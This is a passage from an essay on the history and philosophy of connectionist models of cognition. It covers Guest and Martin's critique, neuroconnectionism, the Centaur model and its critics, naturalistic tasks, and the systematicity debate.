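Guest and colleagues argue that neuroscientists confuse these two kinds of copying. Many say that the mind is a computer, which implies that very different machinery could do the same job. But they then judge networks by how closely the networks' internal activity correlates with brain recordings, as if the machinery had to match. Guest and colleagues call such correlations "utterly misleading" for anyone who believes that the mind is a computer. They point out that two identical laptops can show completely different pixels if one is playing a video and the other is running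 programming tools.

The laptop example is a poor match for the research, because neuroscientists show the network and the brain the same images. The larger argument also assumes that someone who sees the mind as a computer should care only about what it does. The engineers could ignore IBM's circuits because they wanted a working substitute. A historian who wanted to know how the ES-1040 worked would have to look inside it, because so many designs could run the same programs. Neuroscientists, like the historian, mostly want to know how a particular system works, so if they accept multiple realizability, they have a reason to want recordings from inside the brain.

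The charge of contradiction is more convincing against researchers who make both of the conflicting claims themselves. Someone who says that only prediction matters and then describes a network as the brain's mechanism has claimed more than prediction can support. So has someone who accepts that many mechanisms could fit the data and then treats one fit as settling which mechanism is right.

### Whether 2010 is the right place to divide

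Other writers divide the history differently. The LibreTexts chapter uses "New Connectionism" for networks that are both powerful and trainable, and "Old Connectionism" for earlier networks that were only one or the other. This puts the networks of 1986 and 2012 in the same group. Papert used "modern connectionism" for the work of the *Parallel Distributed Processing* group, which Guest and Martin call classical. *The New Associationism* (2026) also places the networks that philosophers and psychologists attacked in 1988 in the same programme as those that now play Go and write poetry.

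These schemes do not really conflict with Guest and Martin's, which sorts researchers by what they want rather than networks by what they can do. But the researchers do not divide neatly at 2010 either. In 2023, Guest and Martin cited the 2004 sentence by Rogers and colleagues and a 2017 paper on infant learning by Mareschal and French as examples of strong claims from "the classical connectionist approach". The 2017 paper takes a classical approach but appeared well after 2010. In the 2004 sentence, Rogers and colleagues take a match with human performance to suggest something about human mental processes, an inference that C's stated goal should discourage.

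The classical aim of exploring the implications of an idea has also survived among people who study deep networks. *An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* (Benjamin, Beyer and Kloots, 2026) describes how Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli exactly solved the equations for learning in a deep network. The solutions show how learning can advance in stages, as it does in children, and why a learner may temporarily believe in connections that do not exist.

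Classical connectionists also disagreed about what their models were for. In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green found it unclear in what sense the models were theories, and asked why anyone should pay attention to them if they were not. C and M therefore work best as names for two attitudes that existed in both periods. The balance plausibly shifted towards prediction after 2010, when networks became good enough to predict brain recordings. But a table of selected quotations can't show that it did, because that would require counting the stated aims of many papers from both periods.

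### Whether better theory could prevent AI winters

Guest and Martin's most ambitious claim is that deeper engagement with metatheory could "obviate the cycle" of AI winters and summers. Guest (2026) put this slightly more softly in *The metatheoretical calculus of connectionism*, a talk at the University of Sussex, saying that the field could "obviate and reflect on" the cycle. The reasoning is in the 2023 paper, where Guest and Martin say that faulty inference contributes to "overpromising and underdelivering". If researchers claimed only what their results supported, they would cause less of the disappointment that leads to AI winters.

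The winter after 1969 gives this some support, since many readers thought Minsky and Papert had proved more than they had. McClelland notes that their arguments rested partly on limits Rosenblatt had placed on himself, such as units that could only be on or off. Readers who had separated those assumptions from the general idea of a network would have had less reason to give up on neural networks.

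But McClelland's history also shows how much depended on computing power. Rosenblatt tried to train hidden units and got a slight effect in the right direction, but lacked the computer time to pursue it. His IBM 704 performed 4,000 operations a second, and a desktop computer from 2008 could have done a year of its work in less than ten seconds. When Rumelhart first tried backpropagation on exclusive-or, the program ran for several hours without solving the problem, and he thought the algorithm didn't work. About a year later he tried again on a faster computer and left it running overnight, and by morning it had solved the problem. Better metatheory might have encouraged him to wait longer the first time, but the slow computer would still have held him back.

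Winters also depend on people outside the research field. Guest and Martin describe the current boom as driven by the technology industry, and investors can withdraw their money whatever psychologists conclude about good explanations. The claim is more plausible if limited to networks as scientific models. A field with clear reasons for using networks could keep using them after money and enthusiasm moved elsewhere, as James Anderson and Stephen Grossberg did in the 1970s. Their work with continuous activations helped make backpropagation possible.

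## The dispute over deep networks as models of cognition, to 2026

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest defence of what Guest and Martin (2025) call modern connectionism. It came partly from Guest and Martin's own institutions in Nijmegen. It uses the term "neuroconnectionism" for work that models behaviour and brain activity with artificial neural networks. Its co-authors include Kriegeskorte and Kietzmann, whom Guest and Martin quoted in 2023.

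### Judging a programme by its progress

Doerig and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In his account, scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that they do not test directly and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they test and revise. A programme is progressive if it keeps producing new ideas and predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if its members mostly keep confirming the same few ideas.

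This can be sensible. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, for example, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. They gave up the laws only in the twentieth century, after anomalies had built up that no such adjustment could remove.

The core claim of neuroconnectionism is that brain computation is best understood through networks, which researchers define by their architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. Any particular network belongs to the protective belt, the part researchers can revise without giving up the core. Doerig and colleagues therefore call the failures of particular networks "signposts, not roadblocks". If adversarial images fool a network, for example, researchers conclude that it lacks something that makes human vision robust, and try to find out what.

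Their best evidence is the recent history of vision models. The networks of the early 2010s passed information only forwards, whereas the brain also has feedback connections. When researchers added feedback, the networks matched the later part of the brain's response better. The early networks also needed huge numbers of labelled images, which no child receives. In Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's 2014 comparison, models trained without labels failed to match IT, but newer networks that learn without labels match neural data at least as well as those trained with them.

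Networks have also led to discoveries. Researchers have used them to design images that activate particular neurons more strongly than any natural image does. Bao and colleagues derived a map of object features from a network and found that it fitted the responses of cells across monkey IT cortex, including regions where nobody had been able to describe what the cells respond to. These results are stronger evidence than a good fit to existing recordings, because the researchers used the networks to decide what to test.

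Doerig and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their approach. They accept multiple realizability, so they want networks to match people in behaviour, errors and neural activity together. They note that when researchers predict each cell's activity from a weighted sum of network units, a single unit could in principle account for thousands of cells. They also report that improvements in object recognition no longer improve predictions of neural firing, and they take this as a reason to build their own models instead of borrowing them from engineers.

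The breadth of the core is a problem. Doerig and colleagues count most networks as neuroconnectionist if a researcher can explain how the model relates to biology and what it tests, so researchers can respond to almost any failure by trying another network. Lakatos held that scientists should abandon a core when protecting it becomes too cumbersome, but no fixed number of failed repairs marks that point, so it is a matter of judgement. The defence works well against someone who rejects all networks because of one bad result, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular network explains anything today.

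### Centaur

That question came up in July 2025, when *Nature* published *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced a model called Centaur. They wanted one model that could predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on a narrower set of data.

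The data, a collection called Psych-101, came from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers turned each experiment into a transcript with the instructions, what the participant saw, and which key the participant pressed. During training, they scored the model only on the key presses. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained small added modules, equal to 0.15% of its size, for about five days on one GPU.

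They measured fit by negative log-likelihood. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person actually made, its score for that choice is −ln p, so a lower score means a better fit. A probability of 0.8 gives 0.22, and an even guess between two options gives 0.69. The table shows average scores on data the researchers had kept out of training.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
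|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No model available |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment, but some of them predicted poorly outside their own domains. In a game with three slot machines, for example, the specialised model scored 0.98, only a little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

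Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play without showing it any human choices. In the horizon task, a slot-machine game that tests how people explore, it earned an average of 54.12 points, while people earned 52.78. Although they had trained Centaur only on behaviour, its internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people doing a decision task better than Llama's did. On scans of people reading sentences, its correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's.

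The most interesting part of the paper is its attempt to derive an explanation from this work. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a rule from the data in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. On the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, a formal model of this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better).

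The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings when a more reliable expert favoured it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two heuristics, and the new rule scored 71.7. It fits as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it. A psychologist could test it by varying the experts' reliability and checking whether people's choices shift as the rule implies.

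### Prediction without explanation

Guest told The New York Times (2025) that "prediction in this context is a red herring" because Centaur's developers had not used a theory of cognition to build it. Binz agreed that the model did not yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had tested Centaur severely and that it lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. It recalled up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, whereas people commonly manage about seven, according to press coverage quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). Psych-101 includes digit-memory experiments, but learning to predict people's answers in them did not give Centaur a human memory limit.

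A model can also predict a person's choices well and still behave nothing like that person. Suppose someone chooses slot machine A for 55 rounds, notices that B now pays better, and chooses B for the next 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the model made its own choices, starting with A, it would never switch to B.

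Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this distinction to test Centaur on three tasks. In a game where the better machine changed halfway through, Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices, which came from a simple learning model rather than from people. But it adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning, Centaur, which had not been trained on the test, made many more errors than people.

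The remaining task was the horizon task, on which Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's play was human-like. Namazova and colleagues used a different measure, whether players give up the best-looking option more often when they have many choices left. People do, since they have time to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Both findings can be true, because two players can earn similar totals with different strategies, but the task was designed to detect the effect that Centaur did not show.

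In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) retested Centaur on the four tasks on which it had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. They conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on statistical cues in the data.

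The instruction to output J is not a fair test of this, because Centaur is meant to predict what the person in the transcript did, and that person did not always press J. Liu and Ding got a more informative result when they removed everything from the transcript except the key presses, leaving Centaur with no information about the options or rewards. It still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks, so much of what it predicts must come from regularities in the sequence of presses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. It did significantly better with the original text, so it was also using the other information there.

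Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur has a more basic problem than any test result, because a theory of cognition has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall over time, or better memory for long lists than for short ones. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if the data contained it, and that it is therefore heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They add that it has 7,000 weights for every choice in the data. That figure overstates how freely Centaur could be fitted to the data, since Binz and colleagues trained only about 105 million weights, or ten per choice.

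Centaur's makers can reply that the trained model does rule things out. In a game that involved predicting other players' moves, people found human players easier to predict than an artificial one. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for the artificial one. But this pattern reflects the data Centaur was trained on. Training it on the records of another species, or of a machine, would presumably have produced a different Centaur, and nothing in its design explains why people are the way they are. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that Centaur's proponents treat matching behaviour as enough for cognition without defending that assumption.

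A researcher with M's goal of prediction would conclude that Centaur is the best account so far of the experiments in Psych-101. Kubilius's stricter version of that goal, though, requires a model to hold for every input it is supposed to cover, and Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur covers any experiment expressible in language. The 256 digits and the card-sorting errors therefore count against it even when the goal is prediction. A researcher with C's goal would ask which idea about the mind Centaur was built to explore, and would not find one. The rule about expert ratings would interest that researcher much more than the model that helped to find it.

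### Natural tasks

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, want to combine broad prediction with theory. They open with the value of making theories concrete, citing Guest and Martin (2021) and McClelland (2009), and they distinguish their approach from Centaur. They want models that come from a theory and perform the same tasks as people, in conditions increasingly like ordinary life. Researchers would then analyse the successful models to find the principles behind their behaviour.

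Laboratory tasks can mislead. Mice typically need about 10,000 trials to learn a simple two-choice task, and even then get only 67% right. But when let loose in a maze with 63 junctions, they learned an efficient route to a reward after finding it about ten times. People's responses also depend on the task. When asked in writing whether they would push someone off a bridge to save five others, 10% said yes, but in virtual reality 65% did it.

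The other reason concerns multiple realizability. Simple tasks have many possible solutions, and harder or more varied tasks have fewer, so a model that handles the varied tasks is more likely to work as people do. The two exclusive-or networks from earlier illustrate this. Suppose the hidden units must also carry enough information to tell which input is on when only one is. The network that counts its inputs cannot meet this requirement, but the other network can. The added task therefore rules out the counting network, which no amount of testing on exclusive-or alone could do.

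This is a good reply to Guest and Martin, but it only makes a shared mechanism more probable. The extra tasks also have to be ones that people perform. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments and still had no human-like memory limit, so variety alone is not enough.

Carvalho and Lampinen give an example of a network helping to explain conflicting findings in neuroscience. Researchers had long disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region best known for memory, to spot the odd one out in a set of pictures. Some said that they do when the pictures are "complex", and others found no such pattern. Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through a vision network. People needed the region when the network could not find the odd one out, but not when it could. The two sides had been using "complex" to mean different things. The researchers used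 the network as a stand-in for one part of the brain to test a claim about another, without having to treat it as a model of the whole mind.

### What success teaches about learning

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild leaves open how well AI systems model the brain and asks what would follow if they turned out to be useful models of human learning. He answers that a modest associationism would follow, the view that learning consists of gradually adjusting associations in response to experience.

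He argues that most of the successes depend on supervised learning, in which a system corrects its errors against known answers. These answers need not come from a teacher, because engineers have found ways to get them from the data. A language model predicts a missing word, which is in the original text. An image generator learns to identify noise that the engineers added. A chess program learns to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as the target. Something similar may happen in brains, where dopamine signals track the difference between expected and actual reward.

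For decades, critics said that mechanisms of this kind were too weak to produce structured thought. Rothschild is right that this argument has nearly collapsed, because current AI systems do many things that critics said such systems could not do. This removes an objection to the idea that people learn in the same way, but it does not show that they do.

Most language models also learn from far more text than any child hears, so their success does not show that the same mechanism could work with a child's experience. Carvalho and Lampinen cite studies in which networks learned some complex grammar from human-like amounts of text, and these studies are more relevant to children than the performance of the largest models. Rothschild himself adds that the successes depend on architectures no associationist had imagined and give little support to the idea that people learn most things in a domain-general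 way.

### The systematicity objection

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known objection to connectionism in 1988. They pointed out that human abilities come in groups. For example, anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They called this systematicity and asked for an explanation of it, so their objection was about more than what networks can do.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language that has two names, a and b, one relation, R, and four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these sentences as a list and behave perfectly, but a list doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four, since a list of three would work just as well. If the mind instead builds sentences by putting a name on each side of R, anyone who can form aRb has everything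 needed to form bRa. Symbolic theories therefore predict systematicity by default. In a network, "John" and "Mary" need not exist as separate parts that can change places.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met the challenge. They trained a network on many small artificial languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network had to work out each new language from a few examples and apply an operation to a word it had seen only on its own. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network could match human systematicity.

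Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it had trained on. These failures count against this network and this training method, but not against networks in general. Their more important argument is that even if the network had behaved perfectly, Lake and Baroni would still have had to explain why it was systematic, and why a mind of that kind had to be.

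Doerig and colleagues point out in reply that, by the universal approximation theorems, networks can in principle implement symbolic systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have agreed, since they suggested that connectionists should study how the brain implements symbols. But showing that some network could be systematic does not explain why all people are.

Symbolic theories have a weakness here too. As Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge, one can write a symbolic grammar that allows a only on the left of R, and a mind with that grammar would understand aRb but not bRa. They reply that such a grammar is more complicated and would need a special reason. That is plausible, but the explanation then rests on simplicity as well as on symbols. A connectionist could try a similar reply by showing that networks with some simple, independently motivated design nearly always become systematic. Paul Smolensky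 took up the challenge in the 1980s by proposing networks that combine separate patterns for a word and for its role in the sentence.

### Models that owe no numbers

The symbolic account of systematicity explains something without making numerical predictions. This fits the view Guest and her colleagues defend in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* (2026), a commentary on a 2025 paper by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues about difficult research problems in psychology. They write that computational models of cognition are not containers for observations and should not have to supply numerical predictions. A cognitive model connects a theory with data in both directions, while a statistical model summarises the data, and they think that confusing the two causes many of psychology's problems.

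On this view, Centaur's scores are the wrong kind of evidence, however good they are, because Centaur serves as a statistical model. The distinction is useful, and several of the best models discussed here do not depend on exact numbers. For example, the interactive activation model explains why readers identify the P in SPET more easily than the P in XPQJ, and that explanation would hold even if the model's estimate of the difference were somewhat wrong.

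Even a model that doesn't have to predict numbers must make claims that could be wrong, such as which of two letters is easier to read or which kinds of mind cannot exist. Numerical predictions are often the most practical way to do this. The rule about expert ratings, for example, began as a sentence in plain English, and the researchers found what was wrong with it by comparing its predictions with Centaur's, choice by choice.
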